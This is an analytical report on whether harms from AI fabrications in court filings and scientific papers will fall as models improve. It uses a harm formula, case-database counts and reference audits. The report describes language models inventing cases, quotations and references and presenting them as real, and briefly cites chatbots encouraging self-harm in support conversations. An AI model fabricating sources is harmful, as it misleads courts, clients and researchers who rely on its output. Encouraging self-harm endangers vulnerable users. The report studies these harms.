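# Will fabrication harms in professional work shrink as AI models improve?

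## What counts as a fabrication harm, and how can harms rise while error rates fall?

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and write by predicting which words come next. Lawyers, scientists, consultants and doctors now use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, for research and drafting. Sometimes a model invents a court case, a scientific paper or a quotation and presents it as real. If nobody catches the invention, it can end up in a document that other people rely on.

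The High Court of Justice, in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), described how fake citations reached the court in an English lawsuit. Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and a related company for £89.4 million. He applied to set aside an order giving the defendants more time to file evidence, and did the legal research himself, partly with public AI tools. His solicitor relied on that research in a witness statement without looking up the cases. According to the solicitor's counsel, a barrister also saw the papers and did not flag anything false in them. Al-Haroun and the solicitor both submitted statements to the court, where a judicial assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge handling the application.

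### Fabrications, misrepresented sources and harm

The 18 missing cases are fabrications, meaning content that an AI system invents and presents as real. Many of Al-Haroun's other citations are misrepresented sources, meaning real cases that did not support the point he was making. The common term "hallucination," which means plausible but false AI output, covers both. AI systems can fabricate facts as well as citations. The Jerusalem Post, in *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, reported that ChatGPT had invented police testimony.

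Researchers draw the line around "hallucination" in different places, and the rate they report depends on where they draw it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort the faults in American court filings into five types:

- a citation that matches no case
- a case name attached to another case's reference number
- a wrong page number
- a quotation that does not appear in the case
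- a real case cited for something it does not support

When they measure error rates, however, they count only missing cases and mismatched names, and they call the result a lower bound. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, treats invented cases as only the simplest failure, because a legal claim with a real citation can still lack support. A model that stopped inventing cases but still misread real ones would look much better on a count like Liu's. It might not do much less damage, since a reader can discover a missing case by searching for it but has to read a real one to see that the model misread it.

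Definitions vary just as much for scientific references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, applies a strict rule. It counts a reference only if repeated manual searches find no matching publication and the entry contains demonstrably false details, so a missing author or venue is not enough. *CiteAudit* (2026) formally defines a hallucination as a reference for which no authoritative record matches all the essential details (title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year). *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) is looser still. It counts every citation that scores too low on an automatic title match, and most of the citations it counts fall into a group labelled "probable real". Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, give these varying definitions as one reason results are hard to compare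 across studies. A change over time within one study, under one definition, is much safer evidence than a difference between two studies.

The error rate per use is the share of an AI system's checkable claims or answers that are fabrications, before anyone checks them. Citations are the easiest kind of claim to study because, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out, a paper's identifier either leads to the right paper or it does not, whereas the truth of a free-text statement is often ambiguous. An invented fact in a consultancy report or a medical note may have no identifier to check.

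The escape rate is the share of fabrications that pass every check and reach the finished, filed or published work. All 18 nonexistent cases in Al-Haroun count as escapes, even though the court caught them soon afterwards. An incident is a finished piece of work found to contain a fabrication, and a recorded incident is one that somebody noticed and logged.

Harm is the damage a fabrication does. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, listed several kinds. The other side spends time and money exposing the fakes, the court loses time it owes to other cases, and the client may go without arguments based on real precedents. He also mentioned damage to the reputations of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions, and growing cynicism about the legal system. The size of the damage varies widely. In the Ayinde half of the High Court's judgment, a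 barrister and a law centre each had to pay £2,000 towards the other side's costs, in a housing claim that the parties had already resolved. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, lawyers on both sides of a fee dispute had filed briefs with invented cases. The judge, unable to rule on a motion that might have ended the case, cancelled the trial and in June 2026 removed all four lawyers. Their clients had 60 days to find new lawyers.

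### The harm formula and the break-even condition

Total harm over a period, say a year, is the product of five terms:

harm = documents written with AI help × checkable claims per document × share fabricated × escape rate × average harm per escaped fabrication

The share fabricated is the error rate per use, and better models affect this term most directly. It is only one of five terms, so it can fall while their product rises. The hypothetical figures below show how.

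| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents written with AI help | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Checkable claims per document | 30 | 40 |
| Share fabricated | 1% | 0.5% |
| Fabrications produced | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Escape rate | 10% | 10% |
| Escaped fabrications | 3,000 | 6,000 |

In this example, twice as many fabrications reached finished work even though the model became twice as reliable. If the average harm per fabrication stayed the same, total harm doubled too.

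Harm stays level when the yearly growth factors of the five terms multiply to one. With the other terms fixed, the error rate must halve at least as fast as use doubles to keep harm from rising. If use doubles every year for three years, the error rate must fall to an eighth of where it began. If use doubles once and each document also contains 50% more claims, the error rate must fall to a third. A 30% cut in the error rate keeps harm below its old level only until use has grown by about 43%.

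Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern for AI incidents in general in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They separate exposure (the opportunities for harm to occur) from harm per unit of exposure. They call a trend "mitigating" when exposure grows while harm per exposure falls or holds steady, and they warn that total harm can still be large and growing under that label. Their example is conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of bad responses fell from 60% to a third, but their number rose by about two thirds. These figures are good enough to illustrate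 the mechanism, but they are rough. Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated them from OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to the whole market, and have only medium confidence in them.

Other factors probably won't stay fixed as error rates fall. Liu and colleagues expect cheaper drafting to bring more court filings. People also have less reason to check a more reliable model, and if the escape rate rose from 10% to 20% as a result, that alone would cancel a halving of the error rate. Better checking, on the other hand, would reduce harm even if models stopped improving.

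The formula leaves out the hours careful people spend catching fabrications before they file or publish. It also gives gross harm. Mengesha and colleagues note that a full account would subtract any harm AI prevents by displacing other causes, which here would include mistakes people make unaided.

### From claims to whole documents

Courts and journals deal in documents, and a single invented case is enough to get a brief into trouble. The chance that a draft contains at least one fabrication is higher than the error rate per claim, often much higher. Let e be the share of claims that are fabrications and n the number of claims in the document. Each claim is sound with probability 1 − e. If errors strike independently, all n claims are sound with probability (1 − e)^n, and the chance of at least one fabrication is

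1 − (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% and 30 citations, the chance that a document contains at least one fabrication is about 26%. If the model's error rate falls to 0.5% while its documents grow to 60 citations, the chance is still about 26%. When the error rate is small, the chance depends almost entirely on the expected number of fabrications in the document (the error rate times the number of citations), which is 0.3 in both cases. If the document had stayed at 30 citations, the better model would have reduced the chance to 14%.

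The same expression can account for checking. If a tenth of fabrications escape checking, each claim has an e × 0.1 chance of being a fabrication that survives into the finished work. The 30-citation document with a 1% error rate then has about a 3% chance of containing a fabrication when finished.

When error rates are high, reducing them barely lowers the share of documents that contain a fabrication. If a model fabricates 10% of its citations, 96% of unchecked 30-citation drafts will contain at least one fabrication. Halving the error rate halves the number of fabricated citations but only lowers the share of affected drafts to 79%. Early progress can therefore look negligible when measured by affected documents, and later progress looks faster.

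The same gap appears when researchers test models. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), a study of legal tools that search for documents before answering, distinguishes an answer-level measure (how many answers contain a hallucination) from a claim-level one (how dense the false claims are). If a tool starts writing longer answers, more of them can contain a hallucination even as false claims become less dense.

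Fabrications are only approximately independent, because they cluster. A person who never checks will leave many in one document, as Al-Haroun did. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites Ansari's analysis of 100 fabricated citations, which came from 53 papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. If fabrications were rare and independent, nearly every affected paper would contain only one. For a given error rate, clustering means fewer affected documents than the formula predicts, with more fabrications in each. The 26% is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast, but a longer document can still offset a lower error rate.

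### Which terms anyone can measure

The error rate per use has the best data, because anyone with access to a model can give it a set of prompts, look up what it cites, and repeat the test when a new model comes out. The remaining doubts are about definitions and whether test prompts resemble real work. The number of checkable claims per document is also easy to get, at least for citations, because court filings and papers are often public and a program can count their references.

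Documents written with AI help are much harder to count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars as an example of a risk whose rate can be calculated reliably. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and state records also give the miles driven, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile. No comparable register exists for briefs or medical notes drafted with a chatbot. Researchers have to estimate their number from surveys and other indirect signs, and Mengesha and colleagues report that for most types of AI harm, usage data either do not exist or are not public.

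There is almost no data on the escape rate. Calculating it requires seeing both the fabrications that people removed from their drafts and those that got through, and drafts are private. Average harm is nearly as hard to measure. Fines and costs orders are on the record, but a lost argument or a wrong decision based on a fake source may never come to light, and a few very harmful incidents could dominate the average.

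Counts of recorded incidents measure the outcome directly, but they also depend on the share of affected documents that someone notices and logs, which nobody knows. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six stages. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise AI as the cause, a record has to survive and reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope. If 70% of cases got through each stage, only 12% would reach the database. *17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives three likely reasons for an undercount in American courts. Many fabrications go unspotted, judges do not mention many of those they spot, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings the usual databases do not carry. Charlotin's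 running list of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material.

A constant undercount would largely cancel out when one year is compared with the next, but the share of incidents that goes unreported probably changes. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, public attention brings more reports into the AI Incident Database, which relies on news stories and volunteers, while individual incidents lose their news value as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the loss of coverage outweighs the extra attention. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cautions more broadly that accumulated incident data tend to reflect reporting behaviour more than what occurred. Suppose that a list of incidents triples in a year. The true number of affected documents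 grew by only half if the share noticed and logged rose from 5% to 10%, but sixfold if that share fell from 10% to 5%.

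## How fast are fabrications in court filings growing?

*Mata v. Avianca* began as an injury claim against an airline. When Avianca moved to dismiss it, the claimant's two lawyers, whose research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, used ChatGPT to find precedents for their reply. According to Charlotin's entry on the case, the brief cited at least six decisions that do not exist, with quotations. After Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and filed what they presented as copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more invented citations. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had kept defending the cases instead of correcting the record. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his remark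 that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

In a May 2026 copy of Charlotin's list, only four entries are older than *Mata*. They come from Brazil, Western Australia, England and Maine, and all date from the ten weeks before Castel's ruling. By November 2026 the list had passed 2,300 entries.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris, started the list in April 2025 because he could find little data on how often hallucinations reached the courts. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags them. Each entry gives the court, the date, who used AI, the tool if known, the kind of error and what the court did.

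Charlotin counts a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material and discussed AI use in more than a passing remark. He also includes some decisions in which AI use remained an allegation, which he describes as a judgment call. His criteria exclude fabrications that nobody noticed, accusations that the court did not take up, and fake citations with no apparent link to AI.

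That link is usually inferred. Vaquill, a company that sells American legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving lawyers. The database lists the AI tool only as "Implied" in 321 of them and as "Unidentified" in another 145. A few entries are doubtful as a result. In *Gharavi v. Google*, the court accepted that a nonexistent citation came from the research service Bloomberg Law and was an honest mistake. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court never established whether the brief contained hallucinations, and the evidence came from Charlotin's own citation checker.

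The database counts court decisions rather than filings. A Florida appeal, *Russell v. Mells*, has two entries with the same date, and a California case, *Xiong v. Wofford*, has one from January 2026 and another from May. *Bandla v. Solicitors Regulation Authority* has only one entry, although the regulator could not find at least 27 of the cases Bandla cited. Some entries do not concern a party's filing. In one, from November 2025, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order in which a judge had used false quotations.

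Many of the entries record a warning or an order to explain the error rather than a sanction. Vaquill found a professional sanction flagged in only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers.

### From 149 cases to 2,334

Charlotin's database held 149 cases on 9 June 2025 (Austin, 2025). The total reached 690 on 16 December and 712 on 29 December. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported the 712 figure and quoted the policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, who described the problem as "metastasizing in size". Charlotin's page listed 1,522 cases on 30 May 2026, Vaquill recorded 2,184 for 10 October, and Robert reported the newest total, 2,334, on 23 November.

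| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 1.7 |
| 30 May 2026 | 1,522 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The rate of 1.7 a day means little because it covers only 13 days before the New Year. From June to 29 December 2025, the average was 2.8 a day. The pace then nearly doubled and held steady through the summer. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology news site, found a total of 2,022 cases on 7 September, an average increase of 5.0 a day since the end of May. The drop to 3.4 a day in the autumn is harder to interpret because Robert's article does not date its count. If the count was a week old when the article appeared, the pace was 4.1 a day.

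All these figures describe how fast Charlotin added entries, which differs from the pace of court decisions because he did not list every decision as it came out.

### Has the rise stopped?

Robert breaks 2026 down by quarter: 462 cases in the first, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, for a total of 1,390. The database grew by 1,622 between 29 December and 23 November, so the quarterly figures must go by the date of the court's decision, not the date a case was added. The remaining 944 entries must then come from before 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), an October paper on AI models that check legal citations, supports this reading. Demir counts 2,203 matters in the database, 1,264 of them from 2026, which leaves 939 from earlier years.

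At the end of 2025, Charlotin's database listed 712 of at least 944 decisions that courts had already issued. He added the missing decisions, about a quarter of the total, later, and many took weeks to appear. A copy of the database with 912 entries, published no earlier than 23 January 2026, contains at most 862 decisions from before the New Year, so at least 82 were still missing.

Because Charlotin was still adding 2025 decisions in early 2026, the pace of additions makes late 2025 look slower than it was and early 2026 look faster. Older copies of the list show 50 entries at a time in order of decision date, which makes it possible to estimate a daily rate for some weeks of 2025 and compare it with Robert's quarterly figures.

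| Date of decision | Decisions listed | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12–25 May 2025 | at least 23 | 1.6 |
| 4–17 November 2025 | about 50 | 3.6 |
| January–March 2026 | 462 | 5.1 |
| April–June 2026 | 435 | 4.8 |
| July–September 2026 | 376 | 4.1 |
| 1 October–23 November 2026 | 117 | 2.2 |

The 2025 figures come from copies of his list that Charlotin published in early 2026, and later additions may have raised them. Even so, the increase from November 2025 to early 2026 falls from a near doubling to about 40%. Decisions were about three times as frequent in the first quarter of 2026 as in May 2025, and they have become less frequent since.

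Late entries could still undo part of that decline. The third quarter would need 86 more decisions, or 23%, to match the first. That many could be missing, given how much was missing at the end of 2025, but late finds have slowed. Between Demir's count in October and Robert's in November, the database grew by 131 entries, only five of them from before 2026.

Comparing counts made soon after the decisions also suggests a real fall. On 30 May 2026, the newest 50 entries covered 19 to 29 May, or 4.5 decisions a day, even though Charlotin had had almost no time to find any he had missed. The figure for October and November is 2.2 a day, and he had had up to eight weeks to find those decisions. If Robert's numbers were already two weeks old when published, the rate would still be only 2.9. The main alternative explanation is that Charlotin, or the people who send him cases, now search less thoroughly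 than they did in May.

The growth seems to have continued in Britain. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker of confirmed and suspected cases in the United Kingdom. It listed 76 cases on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 on 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*), an increase of about three a week. These additions too may include older decisions, and the numbers are small compared with the American ones that dominate Charlotin's list.

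Recorded court decisions about fabrications probably peaked worldwide in early 2026. The number remains high, and courts issued more of these decisions in the first eleven months of 2026 than in all previous years together. Decisions often come months after the filings they discuss, so a fall that began in the spring would reflect briefs filed in late 2025 or early 2026. The database can't yet show much about filings from this autumn.

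The steep rise before the peak is also less certain than it looks. Vaquill counts 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. Charlotin began collecting decisions in April 2025 and had to go back and find the earlier ones, which few people had been tracking. Some of the fifteenfold jump from 2024 to 2025 must therefore come from the database starting in 2025.

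Charlotin attributes the recent decline largely to better models and tools. The timing fits, but his data cannot rule out other causes. Lawyers may be checking more, or judges may have stopped remarking on a familiar problem.

### Why the total is not a rate

Calculating a fabrication rate requires knowing how many filings people wrote with AI, which researchers can only estimate. The best attempt so far, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, covers complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) in four American state courts. Stanford researchers used filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI writing, then estimated what share of other complaints resembled those filings more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara County, California, that share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026.

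The researchers consider this estimate conservative. It could easily miss lawyers who use AI and then edit the text heavily, because the known examples all come from people whose errors a court noticed. The researchers also found that one detector marked from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* raises a similar objection to another study of court filings, which relied on the detector Pangram and cited an accuracy test that did not include legal text.

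Even on rough figures, recorded fabrication cases are few compared with the number of lawsuits filed. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 41,490 federal civil cases in fiscal year 2025 alone, The Decoder reports, while Vaquill found 885 entries for self-represented litigants in all American courts over all years. Charlotin himself told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The database does not show, however, how many cases went unrecorded.

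If AI drafting spread as fast elsewhere as it did in Santa Clara, recorded cases per AI-assisted filing may have fallen well before the total number of cases levelled off. The total would then have been rising because more filings used AI. This is plausible, but it depends on the share of fabrications that courts notice, which has also been changing.

Fabrications are easier to find now than in 2023. Opponents and judges know to look for them, and Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, for checking citations against real court records. Legal databases have also started to mark decisions that discuss fabricated citations, a practice that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) examines. Charlotin's entry for a Tennessee case from November 2025 reproduces an editor's note warning that the opinion discusses nonexistent citations. A standard note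 like this makes such decisions much easier to search for. Better detection inflates the recorded growth, so the true rise up to early 2026 was probably smaller. It also makes the later fall in recorded cases stronger evidence of a real decline, unless judges have begun to let errors pass without comment.

Totals depend as much on which cases are counted as on how they are found. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's review of published judgments, which found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Lee added nearly that many to his tracker in eight weeks, but his count covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected cases. The Bureau's count is broader in one respect, because it includes problems other than invented law. In one case, a police officer had Microsoft's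 Copilot write a victim's personal statement, with instructions to make it as tear-jerking as possible.

A random audit would avoid most of these difficulties. Researchers would draw filings at random, look up every citation whether or not anyone had challenged it, and repeat this each year. The Stanford team's collection of complaints is a partial step, but the team measured AI drafting, not false citations. Briefs would be a better target because complaints usually cite little case law. The samples would have to be large. If 1% of briefs contained a fabrication, a sample of 1,000 would turn up about ten, too few to tell whether the rate had halved by the following year. With 5,000 briefs a year, a fall from about 50 to about 25 would be clear.

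### Real cases cited for things they do not say

Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, involve a misrepresented source. Many entries list both an invented case and a misrepresented one, so the categories overlap.

Some courts think the types of fabrication in filings are changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February 2026 opinion in which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. If so, a fall in recorded cases could partly mean that errors have become harder to spot.

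Charlotin's entries do not show a steady shift of this kind. Misrepresented material appears in 21 of the 50 entries for 4 to 17 November 2025, 22 of 50 for 3 to 15 December, 17 of 50 for 9 to 23 January 2026 and 28 of 50 for 19 to 29 May. The last figure is the highest, but samples of 50 vary this much by chance. Outright invention was also still common in late May, when 42 of the 50 entries listed at least one fabricated item.

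The 42% figure probably understates misrepresentation's share of AI errors in court. A misreading shows only when someone reads the cited case, so a brief that misstates six real cases and invents none may never raise suspicion. If models stop inventing cases before they stop misreading them, misreadings will make up more of the remaining errors, and Charlotin's total could fall faster than the number of defective briefs.

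## How fast are invented references spreading in scientific papers?

Researchers can systematically audit scientific papers for invented references, which still hasn't been done for court filings. Public archives hold millions of papers with their reference lists, and a program can search for each reference in databases that index most of the scholarly literature. Researchers can then calculate what share of references are invented and track it each month.

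### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Three of their four sources hold preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed journal articles, mainly in biomedicine, and the team took a random 10% sample of it.

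The check had three steps:

1. Software extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that were not academic references and repaired titles that the software had garbled. After a second search, 1.54% of references still had no match.
3. The team looked for the rest on Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a clear record of it, or if several papers cited the same title.

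Many of the references that remained unmatched are real but have formatting errors or point to publications that the databases do not index. Papers from before ChatGPT contain such references too. The unmatched share stayed fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply, so Zhao and colleagues subtracted the earlier level and treated the excess as fabrications. This method estimates how many references are invented but cannot identify which ones.

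| Collection | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, but nearly two thirds of the invented references are in PubMed Central, whose papers have all passed peer review. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Their arXiv data stop in August, so part of that total assumes the trend continued through December. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out, and had not slowed by the end of the data.

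The subtraction works only if ordinary mismatches stayed about as common as before, and they may not have. If databases take months to index new publications, for example, the search will miss more real references in recent papers than in older ones. But other evidence points to AI. Excess unmatched references are more common in the arXiv subfields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same relationship holds across individual papers.

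The method also misses some fabrications. It checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. An invented title can also pass once several papers have cited it, and this is becoming more likely. Zhao and colleagues found a steep rise since 2024 in references that match no real publication but appear on Google Scholar because other papers cite them. They regard their total as a lower bound.

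Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. A few fraudulent or wholly machine-written papers therefore cannot explain the rise. More likely, many authors accept a list of mostly real references from a chatbot without looking up every one.

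One invented reference in a list of 40 probably does less damage than an invented precedent in a short brief, where the argument may depend on it. But invented references still distort who gets credit. When they name real researchers, those researchers tend to be prominent already, with 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references.

### One biomedical paper in 277

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published a separate audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central, dating from January 2023 to February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares their audit with Zhao's.

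| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The share of papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold. Fortune (2026) reports that the rate of fabricated references rose more than twelvefold. Both figures can be right if affected papers now contain a few more fabrications each. Topaz told Fortune that not all the fabricated references came from AI, but that the rise went "vertical" in 2024. *‘Give this paper a good review’*, published by Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn and flawed research, puts the sharpest increase in mid-2024, which is consistent with Zhao's timing.

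These figures show no slowdown up to February 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of affected papers grew about 2.5-fold a year. From mid-2025 to early 2026, it grew 1.65-fold in about seven months, or roughly 2.4-fold a year. The early 2026 figure covers only seven weeks, but PubMed Central probably added around 100,000 papers in that time, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

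### Conference papers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and they took up AI writing tools early. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing (NAACL, ACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They searched databases for the references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, flagged 4,104 that had no close match, and checked those by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated if they could find no such paper, or if the nearest match differed in at least two key details, such as title and authors.

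Confirmed fabrications appeared in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, an increase from 0.28% of papers to 2.59%. The rate also rose within 2025, from 1.8% at NAACL in the spring to 1.9% at ACL in the summer and 3.7% at EMNLP in November. At NAACL and ACL, about half of the affected papers came from workshops, which are smaller side events. At EMNLP, nearly 70% were in the main programme or its companion volume, Findings.

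In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran their own software, RefChecker, on accepted papers from three large AI conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and a security conference, USENIX Security. They counted references to works that do not exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, but ignored errors in the year or venue. Usually, fewer than 1% of references failed, but about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 contained at least two likely fabrications. Some award-winning papers also contained likely fabrications.

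The numbers are much smaller in computing education. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, none from before 2025. At SIGCSE TS, the largest conference in the study, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One paper at another conference contained seven, so a single careless author can greatly affect a small field's total.

### Why the rates differ

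| Audit | Papers | What counts | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedicine, 2025 | Fabricated references, among those with an identifier | 0.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four collections, 2020–2025 | Unmatched titles above the earlier level | Up by 2 to 23 percentage points |
| Sakai and colleagues | EMNLP, 2025 | At least one fabrication, confirmed by hand | 3.7% |
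| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | At least two nonexistent works or wrong author lists | About 5% |

The estimates differ partly because the studies cover different fields. Zhao and colleagues found markedly higher rates in computer science and the social sciences than elsewhere, so a conference on language models should have a higher rate than a collection of medical journals. The studies also use different thresholds. Russinovich's 5% excludes papers with only one fabricated reference, so the share with at least one must be higher.

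Differences between academic fields cannot explain the gap between Topaz's and Zhao's results, because both teams studied PubMed Central. The smallest increase Zhao's team found in any collection was 2 percentage points, or one additional affected paper in 50. Topaz's team found one affected paper in 458 in 2025. The gap is wider when counted by references. Topaz's yearly rates work out to roughly one fabrication per 12,000 references in 2025, whereas Zhao's team estimated one in 370 for August 2025.

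The most likely explanation is that Topaz's team checked fewer of the suspicious references. Out of 125.6 million references, they checked only the 97 million or so that had a DOI (a permanent code for a publication) or a PubMed number. A paper that doesn't exist has neither, so the team would have left out a fabricated reference unless the AI had also invented a code or copied one from another paper. Topaz's figures are therefore best read as minimums. The tenfold increase could still be accurate if the audit missed about the same share of fabrications each year.

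Zhao's higher estimate depends on subtracting an earlier baseline, and Sakai's data allow a rough test of that method. In 2024, when confirmed fabrications were rare, Sakai's database search flagged 0.44% of references. In 2025 it flagged 0.63%, which is about 840 more references than it would have flagged at the 2024 rate. The papers in which Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabrication contain about 820 flagged references. Some of those may be real, because the team stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one fabrication. Still, the two numbers are close enough to suggest that the method is roughly accurate, at least in that field.

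A raw count of flagged references would be misleading. Only a tenth of the papers that Sakai's search flagged contained a fabrication, and *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 30 of 464 candidates as fabrications. An audit with neither hand-checking nor a baseline would report mostly false alarms.

*Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature. What can be done?* (Nature, 2026) reports that at least tens of thousands of publications from 2025 probably contain invalid references generated by AI. This is compatible with Zhao's total, but Nature's news team made the estimate with Grounded AI, a company that sells tools for screening papers and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

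The true level of invented references in biomedical papers in 2025 is still uncertain by a factor of ten or more. It is much clearer that they have become more common, because teams studying different fields, with different definitions and methods, all found a steep increase.

### More papers or a higher rate?

Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in the two years to September 2026, by arXiv's own count. That growth alone would have roughly doubled the monthly number of invented references if the rate per paper had stayed the same.

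Longer reference lists would also add to the total, but lists have grown little. At the conferences Sakai and colleagues studied, the average list went from 41 references in 2024 to 42 in 2025.

Most of the growth must therefore come from the rising share of papers affected. If the number of biomedical papers had doubled, as it did on arXiv, while the share affected rose tenfold, the number of affected papers would have risen twentyfold. With no change in the share, it would only have doubled. The comparison is loose, because arXiv covers different fields and its doubling extends to a later date than Topaz's data. But the number of papers would have to have grown tenfold to contribute as much as the share did, and nothing suggests growth on that scale.

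A higher rate in published papers does not mean that AI models invent references more often. The published rate is itself a product:

published rate = share of references supplied by AI × error rate per use × escape rate

If the share of references supplied by AI rose from 1% to 10% in two years, while models became half as likely to invent them, the rate of invented references in published papers would still rise fivefold, assuming authors and reviewers caught the same share. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues summarise, models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they produced. The rate in published papers is far lower because most references in most papers did not come from AI, and because some authors check the references AI gives them.

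Zhao and colleagues point out that the published rate kept rising in 2024 and 2025 even as reasoning models and search-based tools improved. They suggest that those tools may have contributed to the acceleration in mid-2024, when AI research assistants that search the web and write up the results began to generate citations automatically. This would explain why the steep rise came so long after scientists began using ChatGPT to polish their prose, but it remains a guess because the audits do not record which tools authors used.

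### Are invented references "a thing of the past"?

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's weekly round-up, *Weekend reads* (2026), carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The headline most likely refers to *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which appeared on 2 November. The Russian magazine TechInsider covered that study on 24 November in Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more").

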